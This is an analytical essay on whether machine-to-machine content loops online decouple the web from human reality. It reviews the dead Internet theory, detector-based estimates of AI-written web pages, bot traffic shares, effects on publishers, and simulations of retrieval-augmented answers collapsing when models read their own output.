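# Whether AI-to-AI interaction on the Internet would decouple machine-made environments from human reality

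## What decoupling from human reality would mean

AI systems now write web pages, rank them, and read them to answer people's questions. A text can pass through several machines before a person sees it, if anyone ever does. In an invented example, the owner of a travel site asks a language model for a page about a small museum. The model has no recent information about the museum and writes that it closes on Mondays, as many museums do. A search engine ranks the page near the top of its results. When a tourist asks an AI assistant whether the museum opens on Monday, the assistant searches, finds the page, and answers no. Someone else compiling a list of things to do in the town asks the same assistant and publishes its answer. The next assistant to search finds two pages that agree, even though the second is based on the first.

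That story illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means answering a question from documents that a search has just fetched. The search engine is a recommender, which is software that chooses and orders what each user of a platform sees. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) uses the word broadly enough to include social media feeds, online shops and the navigation apps that send drivers down particular roads. If the travel site's owner has a program pick topics, write pages and post them, that program is an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions such as browsing, posting or buying rather than only answering prompts. The process is a closed loop when machines select and use machine output, which then becomes the input for the next round.

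The museum's loop is not quite closed. The museum may have its own website, a passer-by may find the door open on a Monday and write a correction, and the travel site's owner probably checks which pages get clicks. These are all human input, meaning anything that enters a loop from people or the physical world.

A machine-made environment is decoupled from human reality when changes in human facts, wants or judgments no longer change what it contains. One can test for this by imagining a change, such as a museum starting to close on Tuesdays, and asking whether the pages and answers about the museum would change too. If they would, even a year later, they are still coupled to it, however loosely. They are decoupled only if they would stay the same whatever the museum did.

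Being decoupled is different from being wrong. Pages that nothing human could alter might be accurate for years, until something they described changed. A feed full of falsehoods can be tightly coupled to people if they enjoy the falsehoods and the recommender follows their clicks.

### Volume, displacement and decoupling

Writers on this subject often conflate three claims, each of which can be true without the others. The volume claim is that machines produce or request most of what is online. The displacement claim is that people produce, see or use less human-made work because machine-made work takes its place. The decoupling claim is that machine-made environments become decoupled from human reality.

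Translation shows that machines can produce much of the web's text without decoupling it from human reality. Live Science's *What is the dead internet theory?* reports, citing a 2024 preprint from Amazon Web Services, that 57.1% of all sentences on the web are machine translations. Even if that figure is accurate, a translation carries over something a person wrote, so what people think still determines most of its content. Machine translation also doesn't necessarily take work from human translators, because nobody would have paid to have a great many of those pages translated.

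In a 2023 article in The New Atlantis, Robert Mariani recalls that Reddit's co-founder Steve Huffman admitted his team had flooded the new site with sockpuppets, fake accounts that let a few people pose as many. Real users liked the posts, followed their example and stayed, so the fake accounts drew in human writing. Mariani concludes that a community doesn't need to tell bots from people as long as the bots behave well. The example doesn't seem to support a conclusion that broad, because people wrote the sockpuppets' posts and had every reason to care what other people would like.

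Machines can replace human writers without decoupling the content from human reality. Prospect's *Is anyone out there?* (2024) cites a 2008 book by the journalist Nick Davies, who described junior reporters rewriting other people's work to produce a story every hour, or even every 45 minutes. The aim was to attract searches with articles on topics such as what time a television dance contest starts tonight. Later owners saw that ChatGPT could do the rewriting and build the news site too. Although this displaces the reporters, the page still earns money because people want to watch the programme. If the broadcaster moved it to another hour, a page with the old time would be of no use to them.

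Displacement does not require great volume. One machine-written answer at the top of every screen might draw many readers away from other sources, while a million machine-written pages that no search engine ever returns draw none. It therefore helps to distinguish the machine-made share of what exists (the pool share), of what systems retrieve or show (the exposure share), and of what an answer cites (the citation share).

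Decoupling can happen without any machine-written content. A well-studied case is predictive policing, in which software decides where police should patrol. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation of it by Ensign and colleagues. Each day the software sends officers to the districts with the highest predicted crime. The officers report the crimes they discover there, and those reports are added to the data used for the next prediction. Officers find more crime where there are more officers, so the software keeps sending them back. In the long run, the simulated distribution of crime looks unrealistic compared with the historical data.

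Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but by chance the records hold 60 crimes for one and 40 for the other. The software sends officers to the district with 60, where they find ten more. The record is now 70 to 40, so the software sends them back the next day. Crime in the other district could double without changing the data. Every entry is still a human officer's true report of a real crime, but the record no longer reflects changes in crime across both districts, because the software chooses where officers look.

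### The dead Internet theory

The popular name for these worries is the dead Internet theory, which originally also assigned blame. Know Your Meme's *Dead Internet Theory*, an entry in an encyclopedia of online culture, traces it to an anonymous post of 16 September 2019 on the message board 4chan or Wizardchan. The author compared the modern Internet to a "hot air balloon with nothing inside", and cited as evidence discussion threads that reappeared a year later with the same replies, acquaintances who had vanished from the web without a goodbye, and fiction that all seemed to follow one template. On 5 January 2021, a user of the Agora Road forum called IlluminatiPirate shared the post with a timeline that put the turning point in 2017, and accused the United States government of an "artificial intelligence-powered gaslighting of the entire world population".

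That accusation is the conspiracy theory itself, and the evidence doesn't support it. One would expect repeated threads and stale fiction if bots were common, but also if people often copied each other. Live Science points out that viral posts resurface on their own, and that people writing for search engines can sound like robots.

The Agora Road thread did cite one source of more substance, a 2018 article in New York magazine. As The Week's *What is the dead internet theory?* retells it, some YouTube employees feared an "Inversion", when fake traffic would become so common that the company's systems would treat bots as real visitors and people as fake ones. This could happen without a conspiracy, because a system that learns what a normal visitor looks like from its own traffic will learn a different pattern when that traffic changes.

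The dead-Internet theory reached a wide audience in August 2021 through The Atlantic's *The ‘Dead-Internet Theory’ Is Wrong but Feels True*, which opens with nearly identical tweets about hating texting, the most popular with more than 48,000 likes. The following month, Boing Boing's *The weird new conspiracy theory that the Internet has been dead* (2021) attributed the same symptoms to ordinary commerce conducted openly. Two years later, Mariani considered the theory half a real conspiracy theory and half a horror story told for fun, and judged it "not true, at least not yet".

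After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, people began using the phrase "dead internet theory" without alleging a conspiracy. In 2024 odd AI-made pictures spread across Facebook, the most famous showing Jesus as a shrimp, and some drew more than 20,000 likes and comments. The Conversation's *The dead internet theory makes eerie claims about an AI-run web* explained them using a definition of the theory in which AI agents create most online activity and content. The Guardian's Alex Hern, quoted in The Week, thought the theory had come too early. In his view, people in 2021 were still writing the posts themselves, though they behaved like robots to suit the algorithms, and by 2024 bots were producing humanlike posts.

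By 2025 well-known technologists were using the phrase in this way. In *Reddit cofounder Alexis Ohanian says ‘so much of the internet is dead’*, Rogelberg (2025) reports Ohanian's complaint about bots and "LinkedIn slop". Rogelberg also reports a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said he had never taken the theory very seriously but now saw a lot of Twitter accounts run by language models. Both remarks are about volume, as are the figures Rogelberg cites, which put bots at between a third and a half of web traffic.

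Other writers use the same words differently. Kappan's *On dead classrooms*, prompted by Altman's post, describes the theory as bots talking to each other in an endless feedback loop, which is close to a closed loop. Muzumdar, Cheemalapati and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Internet Theory*, redefine it for social media as a system of bots, AI content and engagement metrics that keeps real users scrolling at the expense of real contact. They also acknowledge that billions of people still talk to each other online, so a dead Internet in their sense still includes human conversation. In January 2026, the computer scientist Hal Berghel published an article on what remains of the theory without its conspiracy claims. According to UNLV, Berghel's university, the article treats the Pravda network, which spreads disinformation and tries to influence language models, as something the core theory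 predicted. Paul (2026), in *What is the 'Dead Internet Theory' and should humanity be worried?*, asks whether people will still be able to connect meaningfully, which is mostly a worry about displacement.

The journalist Jason Koebler prefers the term "Zombie Internet" to "dead Internet". In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Koebler argues that large parts of the Internet are more than bots talking to bots. People also talk to bots there, people instruct agents to talk to other people, and people who use AI talk to people who do not. This is messier than a dead Internet and harder to reason about, because a person may be involved at any step.

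### Five questions about a loop

Because people and machines are mixed together like this, it is more useful to examine one loop at a time and ask who produces the material, who selects it, who consumes it, who pays, and what comes in from outside the loop.

Prospect, drawing on reporting by 404 Media, describes the loop behind the shrimp pictures. Small entrepreneurs make them with AI tools in countries such as India, Vietnam and the Philippines, where the advertising income from a popular page buys a lot. Facebook's recommender selects which pictures to spread, influenced by likes and comments from fake accounts and from real accounts that intruders have partly taken over. The owners of the real accounts keep chatting in their local groups without noticing. Some of the consumers are people. Others, on the web pages that many of these accounts link to, are click farms that use tens or hundreds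 of thousands of SIM cards to imitate people browsing on their phones. Brands pay for the advertising, and Meta, Facebook's owner, passes part of the money on to the producers.

Prospect concludes that whether any human sees the material is "entirely irrelevant". That may be true of a producer's income in the short term, but it is harder to believe of the loop as a whole. A brand pays for views in the hope of selling something, and accounts run from SIM cards don't buy anything. If the sales never come, brands should eventually stop paying, and Prospect itself ends with the thought that the economy consists of human effort. Still, payment ties the loop to human reality only weakly. It carries some information about whether advertisements work, averaged over a vast number of pages, but almost none about whether anybody wanted a particular image, such as Christ as a crustacean. The networks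 that place the advertisements also earn by the click, which gives them a reason not to check closely whether the clicks are real.

So those who pay for an online environment can differ from those who consume what is in it, and it matters a good deal which of these groups still includes people. (The gradual disempowerment argument, that people lose their hold over institutions that no longer need them, depends on much the same point.) Mariani imagines an open Internet where most accounts are bots, but some people stay because the bots are good company, and their presence brings in enough revenue to keep it running. Nearly everything there is machine-made, but the bots still have to please people to keep that revenue coming in.

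It can also be unclear who consumes a page. In the museum example, only a machine read the travel page, but a tourist acted on its answer by staying away on Monday. Because the tourist never went, they won't discover that the museum was open and won't correct the error. If the assistant had instead said that a closed museum was open, somebody would have found the door locked and complained. Some errors prompt the human input that would fix them, while others prevent it, as the police patrols did.

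### An illustrative model

A small model can illustrate roughly how much human input a loop needs, but it does not describe any measured system.

Let d be the distance between a machine-made environment and human reality, b the error that machines add in each round, and g the share of human input, between 0 and 1. In each round the machines copy what is there and add their error, which takes the distance from d to d + b. People then supply a share g of the next round's material, at distance zero, and the machines supply the rest. The average distance is now

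d(next) = (1 − g)(d + b).

The distance stops changing when d(next) equals d. Putting d on both sides gives d = (1 − g)d + (1 − g)b, so gd = (1 − g)b, and therefore

d = b(1 − g)/g.

For a loop that starts at distance zero the numbers run as follows.

| Share of human input, g | Distance after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0b | 1.0b | b |
| 0.1 | 5.9b | 9.0b | 9b |
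| 0.01 | 9.5b | 62.8b | 99b |
| 0 | 10b | 100b | no limit |

If half the material comes from people, the environment's distance from human reality, d, stays at b, the error added in one round. If a tenth comes from people, d stays at 9b, and if a hundredth does, at 99b. With no human input, each round adds another b, and d grows without limit.

By the definition given earlier, only the bottom row is decoupled. At g = 0.01 the environment still responds to a change on the human side, but it takes about 69 rounds to move halfway towards it, compared with one round at g = 0.5. After ten rounds, a loop at g = 0.01 has drifted 9.5b and a loop with no human input has drifted 10b, so it would be hard to tell them apart with real data.

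The model leaves out a lot, including any change in g as the loop runs. Displacement could lower g if writers who lose their readers stop writing. A fall from 0.1 to 0.05 would move the resting point from 9b to 19b. But people who encounter more errors might also send in more corrections, which would raise g.

It also assumes that human input arrives at distance zero. Pedreschi and colleagues give good reason to doubt that, since users' choices train the recommender and the recommender shapes their next choices. A person's click therefore partly reflects the last recommendation. They cite a theoretical study by Jiang and colleagues in which a recommender with perfect knowledge of its users' tastes made their interests degenerate quickly, while some randomness in the users' choices and a larger pool of items slowed the process. Likewise, a blogger who repeats an assistant's answer adds nothing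 from outside the machine-made environment. The effective g is probably smaller than a count of human activity would suggest.

The error term is also crude. If errors in different rounds are independent, they partly cancel, so without human input the distance would grow roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Some errors also have a maximum size. For example, a table of opening hours can be wrong by only a limited amount.

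The model also doesn't account for selection. Correcting the one page that every assistant answers from does more good than correcting a hundred pages that no search returns. Ensign and colleagues fixed their simulated patrols without adding officers. They changed the rule so that the more likely police were to be sent to a district, the less likely crimes discovered there were to enter the data.

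## How much of the web machines now write and read

Nobody has measured the share of human input, g, for the web as a whole, but researchers can estimate the pool share by running a sample of pages through a detector, a program that scores how likely it is that a language model wrote a text. In 2022 Europol, the European Union's police agency, expected AI to generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Estimates from studies of 2026 range from a tenth to a half, mostly because the studies count different things.

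### From flagged pages to an estimate

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the web, dated from January 2019 to August 2026. The snapshots come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies publicly accessible pages about once a month. The team removed menus and other boilerplate, then kept only pages with at least 500 characters of remaining text (about 80 English words).

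Detectors flag some pages that people wrote and miss some that machines wrote. To measure the false alarms, Visokay and colleagues used the 30 snapshots from before 2022, when language models wrote hardly any web text, so nearly every flag had to be a mistake. Their main detector, Open Pangram, learned from labelled examples of human and machine writing. It flagged 4.5% of the old pages that were entirely in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language, although the team had set it to flag only 1% of human-written test texts. The mistakes clustered within sites, which suggests that page templates caused many of them.

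The team measured how much machine-made text went undetected by using published test collections of text known to be machine-made. Open Pangram caught 72% of one collection of English texts from many models.

With both error rates in hand, one can work back from flags to pages. Let p be the true share of AI pages, s the share of AI pages that the detector catches, and e the share of human pages that it wrongly flags. The share of all pages that it flags, q, is then

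q = ps + (1 − p)e, which gives p = (q − e)/(s − e).

A detector with s = 0.72 and e = 0.045 catches 72% of AI-written pages and wrongly flags 4.5% of human-written ones. If it flags 25% of all pages, the true AI share is about 30%, because it misses more AI pages than it wrongly flags human ones. If it flags 6%, the true share is about 2%, and people wrote nearly three quarters of the flagged pages.

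Visokay and colleagues do the same thing with a more elaborate Bayesian model, which uses a range of plausible values for each error rate instead of a single number and carries that uncertainty through to the result. In the model, the false-alarm rate can vary with a page's language, its length and the type of site, and the sample is then reweighted to match the make-up of the whole snapshot. They estimate that 23.6% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, with a 95% credible interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

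The uncertainty is wider than that interval. No snapshot after 2021 is known to be free of machine text, so when a detector flags more pages, there may be more machine text, or the detector may have become worse at recognising human writing, perhaps because people have started to write more like chatbots. The main model allows the detectors' accuracy to shift once, at the start of 2022, and then holds it fixed. Variants that kept this assumption and let the AI share change over time gave between 22.3% and 24.2%. A small trial that instead let the rate of false alarms drift continually gave a final share anywhere from 9% to 22%, with a decline late in the series, and the data could not distinguish between the two versions. A late decline is hard to believe when so many more people are using AI, but the speed-up since 2025 is less certain than it looks.

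The 24% figure comes almost entirely from one detector, Open Pangram. The second detector, Binoculars, needs no labelled examples. It measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, since machine text tends to be more predictable than human text. Binoculars flagged only 8–13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged in the latest snapshots, and it is close to uninformative in the fitted model.

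In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) found the same weakness. They used the website builder Wix to generate 67 sites in September 2026, and their method, which uses Binoculars, detected none of them. It also missed every site they made with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector classified every page correctly in a smaller test, but running it on 100,000 sites would have cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

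### The centre and the edge of the web

Visokay and colleagues also sorted sites by PageRank, which gives a site a high score if many other high-scoring sites link to it. The most central tier has only about 900 domains in each snapshot, including those of WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union. In August 2026, 11.6% of pages in this tier contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the least central tier, which holds nine tenths of all domains. The difference hardly changes when the team compares pages of similar language, length and domain type.

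The two least central tiers hold about 70% of pages and account for nearly four fifths of the growth in AI text since December 2021. They include the websites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor.

People probably see less AI text than the 24% suggests, because some pages get far more visits than others. PageRank can be read as the share of time that someone clicking links at random would spend on each site. By that measure, the most central tier gets about 30% of visits but has only about 4% of pages. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the AI share of the pages a random clicker would see at 16% to 21%. Real people reach pages through search engines, feeds and assistants, any of which could raise or lower that share.

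In 2025, He and Govindan entered 10,000 how-to questions into Bing and examined the sites in the top 20 results that had enough prose to judge. Of these sites, 13.6% had mostly machine-generated prose. For 43.8% of the questions, at least one of the first ten results led to such a site. The median position of these sites was 12th, compared with 11th for other sites, so Bing did little to push them down. How-to questions are a natural target for cheaply produced content, and searches for a particular newspaper's report, for example, would presumably return less of it.

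Much of what people read online is missing from all these samples. Common Crawl cannot reach pages behind a login, posts inside apps, or sites that block it, and most social media posts are too short for detectors. The estimates are less reliable outside English. Visokay and colleagues put the AI share at 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English, but Open Pangram detected only 36% of the non-English machine text in tests, and the second figure ranges from 13% to 18% depending on the assumptions. The difference between kinds of site is more certain, with AI text on about 30% of .com pages and about 6% of .edu and .gov pages.

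### A quarter of pages and half of new articles

Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* gives a much higher figure, estimating that AI wrote 49.9% of new English-language articles in the first quarter of 2026. Graphite, a marketing agency, ran 55,400 articles from Common Crawl through three commercial detectors and averaged the results. Each detector wrongly flagged under 2% of articles from before ChatGPT, and on average missed under 2% of articles Graphite generated with three recent models. The AI share reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years, and has stayed near half since early 2025.

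Half and a quarter can both be right, because Graphite measures what is published in a given period, while Visokay and colleagues measure everything still online, including pages from 2009 that no chatbot could have written. Suppose that a fifth of the pages in each year's snapshot are new, and that machines write half of the new ones. If the AI share of all pages starts at zero, it reaches 10% after one year, 18% after two and 24% after three.

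For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), the Pew Research Center ran the AI-text detector Open Pangram on 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. In July 2026 the detector flagged 10% of all the pages, but 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release. Only 10–15% of pages carry a date in their code, according to Pew's notes on method, so the 35% figure may not hold for new pages in general.

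Using a different method, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues estimated in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026) that about 35% of newly archived sites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. They sampled English pages according to the month in which the Internet Archive first saved them, then ran the longest paragraph of each through Pangram's commercial detector.

| Study | What it counts | Stock or flow | AI share |
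|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | Stock | 24%, generated or edited |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | Stock | 10%, signs of AI writing or editing |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | Flow since late 2022 | 35%, signs of AI writing or editing |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English sites, mid-2025 | Flow | 35%, generated or assisted |
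| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Flow | 50%, mostly generated |
| He and Govindan | English sites first archived in early 2026 | Flow | At least 21%, mostly generated |

Graphite's figure is also high because it covers only articles and listicles, which marketers buy in bulk and language models produce very cheaply. Visokay and colleagues cover anything with enough words, from a hair salon's home page to a comment thread. But Graphite's narrower definition of AI text lowers its figure relative to theirs. It counts an article as AI text only if the AI-written part outweighs the human part, while Visokay and colleagues include pages that a person wrote and a model edited.

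Pew's 10% is harder to explain. Visokay and colleagues used the same archive and detector, only a month later, but put the AI share of English-only pages at 32.8%. Some of the difference arises because they corrected for AI pages the detector missed, and more because they left out pages with little text. But they estimate that without those steps the detector would still flag 13–19% of all English pages. They write that this range brackets Pew's figure, though 10% is below it. Pew may have used a stricter setting, since its detector flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5% for Visokay and colleagues.

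The trends don't quite fit together either. In the invented example, the stock's growth slows from 10 points to 8 and then 6, as new AI pages join a stock that already contains many. Visokay and colleagues find growth speeding up, even though Graphite's flow has been flat since early 2025. This is partly because the flow took two years to reach half. But on rough figures, the share of pages that are new each year would also have to rise, from about a sixth before 2025, when the stock grew 4.6 points a year, to about a quarter since, when it has grown 8.1 points a year.

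Sites may be publishing faster. Among established sites in He and Govindan's Bing results, the median mostly machine-written site had 2.3 times as many newly archived pages after ChatGPT's release as before. Other kinds of page may also have been catching up with articles, or the detector's accuracy may have drifted.

Decoupling depends more on what the AI did than on how many pages contain AI text. If a cheesemaker describes her own cheese and a chatbot tidies the grammar, the page will still change when the cheese does. If she just asks the chatbot for 500 words about cheese, the page probably won't. Detectors are poor at separating these cases. Visokay and colleagues tested them on essays and scientific texts that people had written with a language model, where the model's share of the words was known. Pangram's detectors flagged a quarter or more of the texts that were less than a quarter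 machine-written, while Binoculars flagged fewer than half of those that were more than three quarters machine-written.

Dolezal and colleagues had fifty people fact-check claims from the sampled pages. Months with more AI text did not have a significantly higher rate of false claims, but with only 33 monthly samples, the test could easily have missed a modest effect. Even fully accurate pages could be decoupled from human reality. The study also found that AI pages resembled one another in meaning more than other pages did, with an average similarity of 0.070 against 0.053 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and were about twice as positive in tone.

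### What the machine-written sites are for

He and Govindan provide the best evidence on pages with little human writing behind them, because they judged whole sites. If the same author or model wrote an entire site, a detector's errors on single pages tend to cancel out. He and Govindan took 15 pages from each of 117,069 English sites, and in tests their method mislabelled only 0.12% of human-written sites. Of the sites that Common Crawl first archived in late 2022, 2.0% were mostly machine-generated. The share rose to 25.0% for the first half of 2025 and was 20.9% for early 2026. The drop may only mean that Binoculars, their detector, misses more text from newer models, so they treat their figures as lower bounds.

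Some of these sites existed before ChatGPT. On 14% of the older sites with enough dated pages to compare, the text became distinctly more machine-like after ChatGPT's release. Some publishers also take over old web addresses. CGS.org once belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and later hosted generic blog posts on topics from the weather to tattoos.

About 80% of the machine-written sites had a clear financial motive, compared with 60% of other sites. Many belong to ordinary businesses such as plumbers and clinics, which use a language model to fill out a site that serves as a digital business card. A plumber's site may contain very little human writing and still be tied to human wants, because it is worthless unless people who need a plumber call.

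The ties are weaker for sites funded by advertising. In the largest group that He and Govindan traced to one owner, 18 sites shared an advertising account and held over 290,000 posts. Each site covered one narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every post to a single made-up author. Machine-written sites were less likely than others to offer subscriptions or ask for donations (3.1% versus 8.6%), so they seem to earn their money from people who visit once.

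One group of 32 nearly identical sites, on subjects such as jewellery and science, needed no human visitors. The sites carried no advertisements, and all of them linked to sites in SAPE, a Russian network whose customers pay for links that raise their search rankings. A language model wrote the pages for a search engine's ranking program to read. Human input still came from the customers who paid for the links, but it was unrelated to the subjects of the pages.

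### Machines as readers

By some counts machines now do most of the reading as well. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that bots made 57.5% of requests for web pages in June 2026, according to Cloudflare. The company protects and speeds up websites, and its network serves more than a fifth of the web. In March its chief executive, Matthew Prince, had predicted that bots would not pass 50% until the end of 2027.

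A request is a message that a program sends to a server to get something, in this case a web page. A browser sends one when a person clicks a link, and a bot can send the same message without a click. Suppose ten people are looking for a hotel. Nine of them open one page each, and the tenth asks an AI assistant, which opens twelve. Bots have then made 12 of the 21 requests, or 57%, although nine of the ten people did their own reading and all 12 bot requests were made to answer one person's question.

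Other bots work without anyone waiting for an answer. A crawler copies web pages on its own schedule, for a search index or for training a language model. This difference matters for closed loops because an agent sent by a person brings in some human input, namely what that person wants to know, while a crawler brings in almost none.

Crawlers still seem to make up most AI traffic. The security firm HUMAN, cited by Osmonbekov, attributes 67.5% of it to training crawlers, though their share is shrinking. Traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, so it must have started out tiny. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a Cloudflare report by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, counts all non-human traffic in the figure that passed 50%, though it presents this as a threshold for agent traffic. Among crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify, the report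 attributes 52% of requests in June 2026 to training, up from 22% in spring 2025.

The French technology company Thales puts bots at 53% of traffic in 2026, lower than Cloudflare's figure, yet it dates the crossover to 2023. An analyst whom Osmonbekov interviewed said such disagreements arise because there is no standard measure and no company sees the whole web. Each company counts visits to its own customers' sites, and customers who hire Thales to protect their data may attract more bots than most. Small differences in method can also move the crossover date by years. If the bot share in Thales's data rose from about 50% in 2023 to 53% in 2026, a method that put the share three percentage points lower would date the crossover to 2026.

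Both companies also have to guess which visitors are bots. Their systems recognise programs that announce themselves or match a known pattern, but agents that browse like people can slip through. Detection systems also mistake real visitors for bots. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which they partly blocked 7–15% of real traffic.

Even a perfect count of requests would not measure attention, because a crawler can request thousands of pages that nobody will look at and a person can spend an hour on one. A growing bot share also doesn't mean that people read less. If bot requests grow from 50 to 135 while human requests stay at 100, bots go from a third of the traffic to 57%. Finding displacement would require looking at human visits and what they fund.

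### Visits, money and human writing

Until recently, most publishers let search engines copy their pages, and in return the engines sent them visitors, who brought in money from advertising and sales. An AI answer can break this informal bargain by giving readers so much of what a page offers that they have no reason to visit it.

Suppose a publisher pays a human writer $300 for an article and earns $10 per thousand visits. At 40,000 visits, the article brings in $400. If AI answers take away 40% of those visits, it brings in $240, and the publisher stops commissioning such articles. A machine-written article that costs a dollar pays for itself after 100 visits. AI answers would also take readers from the machine-written site, perhaps more of them because it depends on one-off visits, but the site can survive on an income too small to pay a single reporter. Human work could disappear even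 if no reader preferred the machine's version. Later AI answers would then draw on material with less human input.

The evidence that websites are losing human visits comes mainly from Cloudflare. Weiss and colleagues report that human traffic has fallen by as much as 40% in less than a year in some of the most heavily crawled categories of site. That is the worst case, so the typical loss is smaller, and some of those visitors may have left for reasons other than AI. Weiss and colleagues also estimate that people searching for information now spend only 15 minutes of each hour on the open web.

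Cloudflare has a commercial interest in this story. It sells publishers tools to block crawlers, wants to run the market in which AI companies pay for access, and took some of these figures from a presentation to its investors. Its counts of traffic on its own network deserve some trust, since it is well placed to make them. There is more reason to doubt its announcement that "the old business model is gone", because it is selling a replacement.

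There is less evidence for the second step, that fewer visits lead to less human writing. He and Govindan found a hint of it in the same Bing sample in which machine-written sites sped up. The other sites' newly archived pages fell to a median of 0.7 times the number before ChatGPT. Lost income might explain the drop, but so might a change in what the Internet Archive saves, or the ordinary ageing of websites.

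Publishers have responded by blocking crawlers and by asking for payment. A site can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away, but compliance is voluntary. Cloudflare can block crawlers at the network level, and in 2025 it began blocking AI training crawlers by default on all new domains. Google is harder to block because it supplies about 88% of referral traffic (visits that arrive through a link from elsewhere), by Cloudflare's count, and uses one crawler for both search and AI. A publisher that tries to keep a page from Google's AI therefore risks losing its place in Google's search results.

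Publishers that block AI crawlers can sell access to their content. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 licensing agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, though they concede that licensing is unlikely to replace all the lost income. Licensing is close to ideal for keeping human input in the loop, because publishers are paid for that input even if no person visits the page.

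If a newspaper blocks AI crawlers and has not licensed its articles, an AI system may instead read a machine-made rewrite of one of those articles on a site that allows all crawlers. Blocking could also distort estimates of how much of the web is AI-written, because Common Crawl misses sites that block its crawler. If publishers with paid writers are the most likely to block it, its snapshots overstate the machine-written share.

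Licences also go mainly to large publishers, which have enough material to justify negotiating. The rabbit breeder in Sweden is unlikely to get one, and machine text has grown fastest on small sites like the breeder's.

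## AI search that answers from AI-written pages

Machine text on small sites matters more once AI assistants start answering from it. The loop begins when a person asks a question, such as who the best streamers on the video site Twitch are. The assistant turns the question into one or more searches. The search engine's retriever finds candidate pages, and a second program often re-ranks them. A language model then receives the question and text from the top pages, writes an answer and cites some of the pages. As in the museum example, later searches can retrieve the answer once somebody publishes it, for instance when a marketer has a model expand it into an article.

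One person starts this loop by asking a question and another usually decides to publish the result, but neither has to know anything about streamers. The AI-written share can also grow within the loop. The retriever may return a higher proportion of machine-written pages than the pool contains, and the model may cite a higher proportion than it received.

### When a model reads its own answers

Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, simulated this loop at the marketing agency Graphite. For the Twitch question, they started with six real pages, including Wikipedia's list of the most-followed channels and a TechRadar article about a top streamer that isn't human. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered the question ten times from those pages. All ten answers named Kai Cenat, five named xQc and two named Squeezie. In each round, Druck and Smith had the model expand one of its answers into an online article,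 replaced one of the six pages with that article, and asked for ten new answers. By round 5, all ten answers named exactly the same streamers. They all included xQc, and none included Ninja, who had appeared in many of the first ten.

Part of this is luck. Squeezie at first appears in a fifth of the answers, so if one answer per round becomes a page, there is a 41% chance (0.8 to the fourth power) that the first four new pages all omit Squeezie. Each omission also makes the next more likely, because the new page may replace an old one that mentioned the streamer. A name that is on none of the pages can return only if the model produces it from its training. When Druck and Smith ran the Twitch question nine times, different streamers remained each time.

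The answers also exaggerated majorities. When the model had ten references, a streamer named in about five of them was about as likely to appear in an answer as one named in all ten. A streamer who appeared in the answer then appeared on the next new page too.

Druck and Smith call this RAG collapse, by analogy with model collapse, the loss of variety in models trained on earlier models' output. They tested it in three simulations. The Twitch example comes from Replace One, which runs for 20 rounds. In Replace All, which runs for ten rounds, articles based on the previous round's answers replace every reference at once. Search runs for 30 rounds. The original pages stay in a pool, one new article joins them each round, and a search program picks the ten most relevant passages for the model to read. Search is the most realistic of the three, because the model reads a new article only if the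 search program picks passages from it.

The definition of collapse depends on the type of question. For entity questions, which compare named things such as restaurants or products, a round counts as collapsed when all ten answers name exactly the same things. For editorial questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding, GPT-5.2 compares ten pairs of answers, and the round counts as collapsed if it classifies every pair as paraphrases.

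| Simulation and model | Type and number of questions | Collapsed at start | Collapsed at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All, GPT-5.2 Chat | Entity, 101 | 3% | 88% |
| Replace All, GPT-5.2 Chat | Editorial, 57 | 30% | 91% |
| Replace One, GPT-5.2 Chat | Entity, 101 | 3% | 88% |
| Replace One, GPT-5.2 Chat | Editorial, 57 | 21% | 95% |
| Search, GPT-5.2 Chat | Entity, 101 | 2% | 77% |
| Search, GPT-5.2 Chat | Editorial, 57 | 32% | 75% |
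| Search, GPT-5.2 | Entity, 742 | 7% | 74% |
| Search, GPT-5.2 | Editorial, 102 | 8% | 83% |

Of all 1,528 simulations, 1,216 (79.6%) ended in collapse. The simulations include Replace One runs with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which collapsed 69% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and the type of question. The trend was similar on a less binary measure. In one of the large Search experiments, the share of answer pairs that were paraphrases rose from 22% at the start to 89% at the end.

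A single page that the model had written from its own answer was often enough to cause collapse. By round 2 of Replace One, with one such page among the references, 22.8% of entity questions had collapsed, compared with 28.7% in Replace All, where the model had written every reference by then.

Druck and Smith ran a control simulation without adding self-authored pages, and the answers kept their usual variety. AI authorship alone doesn't seem to cause the collapse. GPTZero, an AI-text detector, classified about 40% of the original references for the entity questions as AI-written, yet only about 3% of those questions started out with collapsed answers.

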